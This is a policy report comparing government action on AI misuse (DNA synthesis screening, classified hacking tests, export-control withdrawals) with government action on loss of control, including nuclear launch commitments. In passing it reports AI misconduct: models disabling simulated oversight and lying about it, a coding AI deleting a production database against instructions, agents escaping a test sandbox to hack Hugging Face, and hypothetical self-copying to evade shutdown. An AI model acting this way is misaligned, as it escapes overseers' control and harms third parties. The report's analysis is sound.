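# Why governments act on AI misuse risks but rarely on loss of control

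## What misuse and loss of control mean, and how to read a government's priorities

Discussions of severe harm from artificial intelligence (AI) often separate two risks. Misuse is harm that a person causes deliberately with an AI system, such as a cyberattack or a biological attack. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is very difficult or impossible. Governments have taken many practical measures against misuse and far fewer against loss of control. The gap narrowed in the second half of 2026, most visibly in Britain.

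The United States is a clear example of the gap. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a new policy on synthesis screening, which means checking orders for custom DNA or RNA, and the people who place them, for signs of danger. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the terms. Anyone who takes federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA strand) with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

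Hacking gets similar attention. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring how well frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, can carry out cyberattacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports that officials finished the testing framework by its August deadline, though companies take part voluntarily. A chemistry test followed in October. The company Scale AI built it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's small AI testing body, which the press was by then calling CAISSI after a name change. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through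 CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the test as a way for agencies to judge a model's risk in chemical applications.

By November, the administration had announced nothing comparable for AI that acts against its developers' intentions. In September, after reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The administration has not explained how it will monitor the pact, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In an October letter, a Democratic senator and a Republican senator were still urging agencies to test models more rigorously for sandbox evasion, which means escaping the closed environments in which developers test them (CyberScoop, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, 2026).

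### Misuse, accident, misalignment and loss of control

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that analysts commonly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, someone intends to do wrong. For example, security analyses by AI companies indicate that state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. In an accident, nobody intends harm, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.

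Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this pair of terms too narrow. An Uber self-driving car that killed a person in early 2018 had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake because they feared an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called such causes structural because they lie in the incentives around a technology, so replacing one engineer would not remove them.

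An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach that location instead of collecting the coin.

Writers differ on where to draw the line between accident and misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes them by what the AI knows. It defines a mistake as harm the AI causes without realising it, and misalignment as the AI taking actions it knows its developer did not intend. By that test, the coin-collecting agent probably made a mistake, since nothing suggests it had any idea what its developers wanted.

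Misuse, accident and misalignment are causes of harm, whereas loss of control is an outcome. Bengio and colleagues count an event as loss of control only if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and no known event meets that definition. A hypothetical example is a system that copies itself onto servers its developer cannot find and keeps working towards its goal after the developer has shut down the original.

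Researchers worry most about loss of control through misalignment, but a person could also instruct an AI system to undermine human control, which would be both misuse and loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable, but that safety measures might also contain an unaligned one. Misuse and loss of control therefore overlap, and some measures are relevant to both.

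### Active and passive loss, and three degrees

In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human oversight. Laboratory experiments have produced small-scale versions of this behaviour. Bengio and colleagues cite models that, when told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about doing so.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes passive loss of control as people handing over important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. This can happen without the systems resisting human control. Competitive pressure and trust in the systems' decisions both encourage it. For example, a welfare ministry might let an AI system decide claims for some years, then find that no employee can reconstruct its reasoning or run the service without it.

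Passive and active loss of control call for different remedies. Requiring a human to make a certain decision guards against passive loss but does little about active loss, in which a system evades oversight. Tests for sandbox evasion address active loss but do little about passive loss. A government can therefore act on one and do nothing about the other. Most research so far concerns active loss that nobody intended.

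Official definitions also vary in breadth. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the risk that people can no longer reliably steer, change or switch off a model. It lists misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible sources, according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to a real incident in which a coding AI wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The incident arguably meets the European definition, since nobody could reliably direct the system, but it does not meet the Safety Report's definition because people regained control easily.

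Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees of loss of control, which they distinguish by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun).

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily. The wiped database belongs here.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
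- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion in economic damage. They got this figure by adjusting for inflation the $1 billion threshold in a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least that much.

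The evidence behind these degrees is thin. Stix and colleagues found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in the 130 works they reviewed, but only 12 had enough detail to estimate economic damage. Those estimates range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, all well above the line for deviation. Because they lacked separate data on persistence, they used the same dollar figures for both axes, so their graph has only one dimension in practice. The degrees are more useful as vocabulary than as measurements. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) draws a similar distinction in a different way, separating cases where recovery is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible.

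Some researchers reject the focus on catastrophe. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. On their definition, control comes in degrees, and people can lose some of it to systems far below superintelligence without any AI gaining it. This may well be the better account of control in general, but it is too broad for comparing governments, because nearly every rule on reliable software would count as action on loss of control.

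### A case that straddles the line

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a supposedly secure internal environment reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) discusses the incident, which arose from a legitimate model evaluation.

For Hugging Face, the incident was a cyberattack, and a cyber-defence agency could treat it as one. It was not misuse, because no person set out to harm the company. Under Google DeepMind's test, whether it was misalignment or a mistake depends on what the agents knew about their developer's intentions. It fits the European definition of loss of control but not the Safety Report's, unless recovery cost far more than anyone has reported. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that many real risks combine several causes or resist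 clear categorisation, and both descriptions apply to this incident.

The case also shows a limit of the American hacking tests. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for loss of control: a system needs the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use it, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Hacking tests measure capability, which is the same whether a criminal directs the model or the model acts on its own. They don't measure whether the model would break into a company unasked. A government that runs only capability tests therefore learns something about both risks, but much more about misuse.

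### Four ways to read a government's priorities

**Words** are the easiest evidence to collect, and they require little of the speaker. The September pact shows how a president can publicly acknowledge a problem without committing anyone to check the result. A government can also do more than it says. The American thresholds for hacking skill are classified, and CAISI has stopped publishing its test reports, so outsiders may be missing ongoing work.

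**Money** is a harder signal of priorities to fake, but budgets give an incomplete picture. By ABC News' figures, CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI). A testing body's total budget doesn't show how it divides the money between misuse and loss of control, and some work addresses both. Uuk and colleagues note that tests of whether a model can copy itself or persuade people are useful against both risks. Budgets also leave out costs that governments impose on others. Companies that sell DNA bear much of the cost of synthesis screening, so a strict screening rule can add little to public spending.

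**Binding rules** seem to be the strongest sign of a government's priorities, but how much they show depends on what they make a company do differently and who checks. The new American screening policy came 15 months after its deadline and does not cover privately funded laboratories. NIST's duties under it depend on available funding, and a later administration can rewrite the policy. The European Code names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess, and a 2025 California law includes it among the critical safety incidents that they must report. Merely counting such mentions would suggest that Europe treats misuse and loss of control alike.

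**The responsible agency** is a clue to what sort of problem a government thinks it has. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI), according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. That suggests a concern with foreign adversaries and attackers but does not prove one, since the senators who wanted more testing for sandbox evasion addressed their letter to the same official. Organisation charts can also mislead. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but former officials told the Associated Press that its staff now report informally to a White House office. It also has no permanent leader.

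The indicators are most convincing where they agree. American synthesis screening has penalties and a named technical agency behind it, while the pact on self-policing so far consists only of stated commitments.

### Five explanations and what they predict

Researchers and officials offer five main explanations for the gap. All of them fit the broad pattern, so they are best compared by what each predicts would happen if the evidence for loss of control grew stronger.

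| Explanation | Claim | Prediction if the evidence improved |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Governments act on harms that someone has demonstrated, and nobody has yet demonstrated loss of control. | Action would rise roughly in step with the evidence, in most countries. |
| Mission fit | Governments act on risks that existing agencies already have the staff, money and authority to handle. | Agencies would take up the parts that resemble their current work, such as intrusions into networks, and neglect the rest until someone created a new body. |
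| Rivalry | States avoid measures that might slow their own AI developers relative to a rival's. | Governments would pay for research and tests but resist limits on development, unless rivals accepted the same limits. |
| Industry influence | AI companies steer governments towards risks whose remedies cost the companies little. | Action would follow what the companies accept, with voluntary pacts well ahead of binding rules. |
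| Psychology | Officials find it hard to take seriously a risk without precedent. | Studies would change little, while a vivid incident would change a lot, perhaps briefly. |

Several of these predictions overlap. Rivalry and industry influence both imply resistance to costly rules, but resistance caused by rivalry would end with an agreement between states, and resistance caused by industry influence would end with a change in the companies' interests. The evidence and psychology explanations predict different responses when new information comes from a research paper rather than an accident. It may be a long time before that difference can be tested, because Uuk and colleagues, who rate the present evidence only "weakly plausible", think researchers could not responsibly stage realistic demonstrations of the most dangerous behaviour.

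A single success also cannot show which explanation of a government's priorities is right. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the momentum behind American DNA screening to security concerns in both parties, industry support for putting screening requirements into law, and a series of biosecurity incidents. Explanations based on evidence, fit with an agency's mission, and industry influence all predict action under those conditions. Cases where the explanations predict different outcomes are more informative, such as when the evidence is strong but companies object, or when no agency is responsible.

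## What governments do about AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks

Governments' main defences against AI-assisted attacks cover synthetic DNA and hacking, and they are weaker than the number of announcements suggests. The American policy on DNA screening takes full effect only in October 2027, Britain relies on voluntary guidance, and the European Union has proposed a law but not yet adopted it. On hacking, the official American position is that developers choose whether to submit their models for testing, though in June 2026 the government forced one company to withdraw two models.

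### How synthesis screening works

A scientist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company that makes and ships the DNA. An AI model might help someone plan a biological attack, but the attacker would still need someone to make the material. Hopkins reports that researchers still see DNA synthesis as the key point for intercepting misuse, because that is where a digital sequence becomes a physical substance.

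Screening procedures differ somewhat between companies. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe both the US government's guidance and the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group. Put together, they work roughly like this:

1. The customer places an order and gives a name, an institution and a delivery address. The company confirms the customer's identity and looks for the name on government lists of people and organisations it must not supply.
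2. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins, and with large public databases. It also works out which proteins the DNA could encode and compares those. If the closest match is a regulated pathogen or toxin, the software flags the order.
3. An expert reviews each flagged order. Many flags are false alarms, partly because dangerous and harmless organisms have some genes in common.
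4. If the match is a real concern, the company asks what the DNA is for and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Members of the consortium supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine government, university, non-profit and industrial laboratories.
5. The company fills the order or refuses it. If it cannot settle its doubts, it should contact the FBI under the US guidance. Consortium members keep their screening records for at least eight years.

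Expert review is the expensive part of screening DNA orders. In 2009 two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed replacing it with an automatic comparison against a list of worrying sequences. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough, and they dropped the idea within months after criticism. The cost problem has since grown, because the price of DNA has fallen steadily while companies still have to pay experts. SecureDNA, a free system that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2019, aims to automate the whole comparison. It encrypts both the order and its database of dangerous sequences, so that customers can keep their designs secret and nobody can extract the list.

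### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

American companies began screening DNA orders before their government asked them to, and long before chatbots became a concern. One supplier, Blue Heron Biotech, agreed to test screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2002 scientists in New York showed that they could make infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and in 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA, which scientists had helped choose to minimise the hazard. That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a group to standardise their checks and, according to Epstein and colleagues, to lobby for rules they considered sensible.

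In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. Separate regulations control who may possess certain other pathogens and some of their genetic material. Neither the statute nor the regulations required DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. The Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary guidance on screening in 2010. A 2023 update, also voluntary, extended the guidance to RNA, shorter sequences and benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

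In December 2006 a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended the stricter approach of tying research funding to the use of suppliers that screen. The White House adopted the idea only in 2024, after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had called for it. AI gave the government a reason to adopt a measure that its own advisers had recommended almost 18 years earlier. Synthesis screening is therefore an imperfect example of governments responding to AI, and it also guards against attackers who never use a chatbot.

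Starting on April 26, 2025, the 2024 framework was to require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that declared they were screening orders. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes a second stage, planned for October 2026, that would have lowered the minimum length for screening from 200 nucleotides to 50. NIST was supposed to write technical specifications and the Department of Homeland Security to design stress tests, but neither had done so when President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

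On May 5, 2025, nine days after the framework's start date, Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 90 days to revise or replace the framework. His order was in some ways more ambitious than Biden's, because it called for stronger enforcement and for ways to extend screening to research without federal funding. In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, a non-binding policy statement, repeated that federally funded institutions should have to use suppliers that screen, and called for enforcement rather than reliance on suppliers' own assurances.

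The deadline passed in August 2025 without a replacement. Hopkins notes that the withdrawal of Biden's order had also made the status of the 2024 framework uncertain. A government web page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said only that agencies would revise or replace the framework and that an update would follow.

In June 2026, life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI also backed it, according to a letter to the White House from Senator Ossoff's office (2026). Ossoff wrote that more than 400 days after Trump's order, it was still unclear whether anyone had produced a new framework.

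### What the November 2026 policy adds

The policy that finally appeared on November 5, 2026, is much stricter than the framework it replaced. Suppliers can no longer simply vouch for themselves. NIST will write the screening standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test screening systems and suppliers. A benchtop synthesiser must block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Verified systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

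The penalties are also serious. Individual researchers can lose their funding, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy ties compliance to the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Universities therefore have strong reasons to police their own laboratories.

Little of this is in force yet, because the government is phasing the policy in over 340 days. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but warned that NIST must do a lot of work in a short time on uncertain funding. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but expected it to create a huge amount of work for institutions' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considered screening necessary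 but only one tool among many, and wanted more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals.

How much the policy covers depends on how much American biology is federally funded, which estimates put at around three quarters. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* gives that figure for the American customers of DNA suppliers, while *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Many suppliers may find it simpler to screen everyone, which would extend the policy's reach, but nothing requires them to.

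Only Congress can close that gap securely, since a later president can rewrite an executive policy. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would direct the Commerce Secretary to issue binding regulations. The bill would require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, according to Cotton's office in *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026). Hopkins calls it the first bipartisan bill to require the private sector to screen. The House has its own bill. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge the two, but its target for passage is early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

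Hopkins counts 18 federal actions on synthesis screening from 2022 to early 2026, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. Attention did increase, but the list includes bills, letters from members of Congress, strategies and reports. Only one item, the 2024 framework, set conditions for people buying DNA. Counting policy documents therefore overstates how vigorously the United States acted, since it had no settled rule during this period.

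### Screening rules in other countries

The UK government published guidance in October 2024 that closely resembles the American guidance of 2023. Customers should say in advance if an order contains a dangerous sequence, and suppliers should verify every customer and ask for updated details every 18 months. Both should keep records of such orders for at least three years. The guidance is voluntary, and Hopkins notes that Britain has no equivalent of the American funding condition.

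The Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 is much stricter as written. It would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union, whoever pays for the research. Member states would audit suppliers, and penalties could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Hopkins expects adoption in 2027. New Zealand's government has also proposed compulsory screening, but a dispute over the bill's provisions on genetically modified organisms has stalled it.

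| Measure | Who has to comply | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US framework, 2024 | Researchers with federal funding | Replaced |
| US policy, November 2026 | Researchers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Phasing in until October 2027 |
| US Senate bill, January 2026 | All suppliers of synthetic DNA | Not law |
| UK guidance, October 2024 | Nobody | Voluntary |
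| EU Biotech Act, December 2025 | All businesses making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposal |
| New Zealand Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers | Stalled |

American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers have a reason to meet American standards. Hopkins thinks American regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That estimate assumes a rule for the whole American market, but the November policy covers only the federally funded part. Industry standards can also apply abroad. Hopkins found no national screening policy in China, but BGI and other large Chinese suppliers have joined the consortium and say they screen.

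### AI models that can hack

A company acted on AI-assisted hacking before governments did. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

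The executive order that set up the American hacking tests followed on June 2. The House Republican Policy Committee's summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026), explains that the concern is AI models' new ability to find unknown flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with very little human help. The order's full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has three main parts.

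Much of the order concerns defence. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure jointly find and confirm software flaws and distribute fixes in order of urgency. Agencies must also help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including powerful AI models where appropriate.

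Another part deals with testing. A model that scores above a set threshold in the classified hacking tests counts as a "covered frontier model", and a developer can ask the government whether a new model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the officials to choose those partners. This limited release may come before the public one. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days of access, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

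The remaining part tells the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The order's compulsory parts apply mainly to the government. For instance, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must issue binding cyber defence directives to civilian federal agencies. Joining the clearinghouse and the testing scheme is voluntary for AI companies, and the order explicitly rules out using the testing provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models. The order provides no new money. Officials must find out whether existing grant programmes have funds to spare for AI tools that detect flaws, and everything in the order depends on what Congress has already appropriated.

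Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department went much further and used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model, and it did. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) includes both episodes in its account of a system that works like licensing, regardless of the order's wording.

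The withdrawal is probably the best evidence that the American government will make sacrifices to address the risks of advanced models. It took a leading American company's best products off the market for almost three weeks, even though the administration says it wants to avoid burdensome regulation of the industry. It is weaker evidence of a settled policy, because other developers can't learn from a sudden intervention against one company what they must do before a release, as they could from a published rule. The government has done little to clarify this. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

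### Loss of control in the June order

The June order's stated aims are to protect computer systems from "external threats", stop adversaries from stealing American technology and develop the country's AI capabilities. It does not mention biology, loss of control, misalignment or AI systems that act against their developers' intentions.

The order's passage on prosecutions comes closest to addressing loss of control. It covers people who use AI agents to gain unlawful access to data, so it assumes that a person is behind the intrusion. Prioritizing the prosecution of such users would hardly have helped with the Hugging Face break-in in July, which no person intended. The order predates that incident and can't show how the administration would have written it afterwards. But researchers had already been discussing the risk for years, and the order doesn't mention it.

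Parts of the order would still help against loss of control. Once someone has repaired a software flaw, neither a criminal nor an escaped AI agent can exploit it. Early access to a model could also let officials study whether it evades restrictions, if they chose to. But hacking ability alone determines which models the scheme covers. A model that was very prone to deceiving its developers but mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, and the government would have no reason under the order to examine it.

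## Why states agree that humans must decide on nuclear launch

Governments have been much more explicit about human control of AI in nuclear weapons than in other fields. The United States, Britain, France and China have all endorsed the principle that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This looks like the strongest exception to the general pattern, because it concerns control of machines and rival states accept it. But the principle only restricts what leaders may hand over to a machine, and they had little wish to hand over this decision anyway.

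### The commitments of 2022 to 2024

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the first joint commitment in July 2022, in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, and described this as long-standing policy. The commitment does not mention AI. The word "informing" extends it to the work that precedes a decision, such as judging whether an attack is under way. People must take part in that work, but the wording allows a machine to do most of it.

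The American government then sought the same promise from its rivals. Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, told journalists that the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*.

China agreed to a narrower commitment, which covers the launch decision but not the steps leading up to it. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). An official Chinese summary made the same point, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

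In December 2024, Congress added its own provision in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The provision makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". It also supports using AI to make early-warning networks and strategic communications more secure and planning more efficient. It contains no penalty and no duty to report. Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the provision, confirms in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it allows AI in early warning and communications as long as people give the final authorisation.

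### The UN votes of 2025

Mexico tried to widen the rule in 2025 with a draft UN General Assembly resolution on nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to the forces. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of these systems as a whole. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines confirming that AI in them will not start a decision on nuclear use by itself. Such resolutions do not bind governments, and Mexico's delegate stressed that this one created no new body or process.

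No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The committee vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. On December 1 the full General Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the UN voting record. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

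France, Britain and the United States voted no, objecting in France's joint *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025) that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits, and repeating their 2022 commitment. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, while Australia and Switzerland voted in favour despite wanting more about the benefits. The three Western powers may have cared more about who defines the promise than about its content, since much of what the resolution demanded resembled what they had already promised in their own words.

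Russia objected to the resolution. Its delegate argued that states with nuclear weapons should lead any discussion of the issue, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. He called the resolution premature because governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). In a separate statement on military AI, Russia named the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons as a suitable forum. The resolution's preamble notes that China, the United States, France and Britain have affirmed human control. Russia is the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the preamble does not list.

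Russia's complaint about definitions had some substance, although it also suited a government that wanted no resolution. Switzerland, which voted yes, also complained that the text ignored what is specific to ensuring human control of nuclear weapons and was too vague about the follow-up work (UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025)).

A companion resolution set up informal exchanges on military AI in general. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia among the five, according to the United Nations' account of the December session. Britain and France did not oppose it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation had warned that the resolution might lead to a global governance regime with centralised control over a critical technology. The United States therefore resisted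 UN talks on military AI generally, while Britain and France seem to have resisted only the nuclear text.

### What the promise leaves to machines

| Text | Who accepted it | What must stay under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper, July 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
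| Section 1638, December 2024 | United States | Carrying out the president's decision |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | 118 states, none of them nuclear-armed | Nuclear command, control and communications as a whole |

Suppose a government used AI for everything the Lima statement permits. One system combines satellite and radar data and reports an incoming attack. Another recommends targets and estimates how many of the country's own missiles will survive if the president waits. A third manages the network that carries the order. The president has a few minutes, reads the recommendation and approves it. This keeps the promise that a human will make the decision, but almost everything the president knows about the situation came from these systems.

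This arrangement is riskier than it sounds because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation even when there is reason to doubt it. People may act on a wrong recommendation without checking it, or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Time pressure encourages this, and so does a good track record, which makes checking the system feel like a waste of time.

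The best-known nuclear false alarm shows how a sceptical operator can help. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered reflected sunlight as the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm false and reported it as such. He distrusted the new system and reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He would have had less reason to doubt a system that had an excellent record and gave a fluent explanation for its conclusion.

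A more accurate machine can therefore make a mistaken launch more likely. The risk is roughly proportional to the number of false alarms multiplied by the share that people believe. Suppose, for illustration, that AI eliminates nine out of ten false alarms, but that people who used to believe 1 false alarm in 100 now believe 1 in 5. The risk doubles, although a human still makes every decision. If people came to believe only 1 in 20, the risk would halve. The Western powers were right that AI could help, but whether it does depends on the operators as well as the software.

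The UN resolution mentions automation bias only in passing, among AI's "inherent technical limitations", and describes it as affecting training data and the design of algorithms. This is misleading because the problem is mainly with the person reading the screen. The resolution is more useful where it warns that AI could distort the setting in which people decide and leave them less time to respond.

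### Limiting delegation and preventing loss of control

The launch rule bars commanders from delegating the launch decision to a machine. This guards against passive loss of control but not active loss, because an AI system could undermine oversight even if no commander had delegated the decision to it.

An AI system in an early-warning network could learn to exaggerate threats if its training penalised missed attacks much more heavily than false alarms. If it also hid the evidence against its warnings, it would undermine human control even though the president still made the final decision. To guard against this, a government would have to test the system for misleading reports, compare its output with data from independent sensors, and make sure that officers could do without it in a crisis. None of the commitments in the table specifies such measures.

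Section 1638 comes closest because it also protects the validation of communications from command authorities. A reliable check would reject a forged launch order whether it came from a foreign hacker or a misbehaving AI system.

Leaders can accept the launch rule without believing that AI could have aims of its own. Those who see AI as ordinary, fallible software have good reason to accept the rule, as do those who want to stay in charge. After the Lima meeting, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

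Leaders also lose little by accepting the rule, since authority over nuclear weapons is among the last powers they would want to give up. A state that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders has the strongest motive to automate. The Soviet Union feared this in the 1980s and built Perimeter, a system for sending launch orders after its leaders had died. By most accounts, even Perimeter left the last step to a few officers in a bunker. Governments therefore had strong reasons to keep humans in charge of launches long before anyone worried about modern AI, so the rule is weak evidence that they are concerned about loss of control.

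### Whether rivals could agree on more

Sullivan read the Lima statement more hopefully. He argued that countries have to start somewhere and build from basic principles, and he called the statement a foundation for further work with China on nuclear risk and AI safety. He saw a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in these fields. At the same briefing, a reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a document from a Seoul conference on keeping AI out of nuclear launches. Sullivan would not explain China's reasons, but noted that the two countries had not had this agreement at their summit a year earlier.

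Some evidence suggests that such commitments last. Sullivan had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would honour the Lima statement. Yet in October 2025, even while resisting global governance of AI, that administration joined Britain and France in repeating the 2022 promise, which is broader than the Lima statement. This shows continuity among allies but is weaker evidence about cooperation with China.

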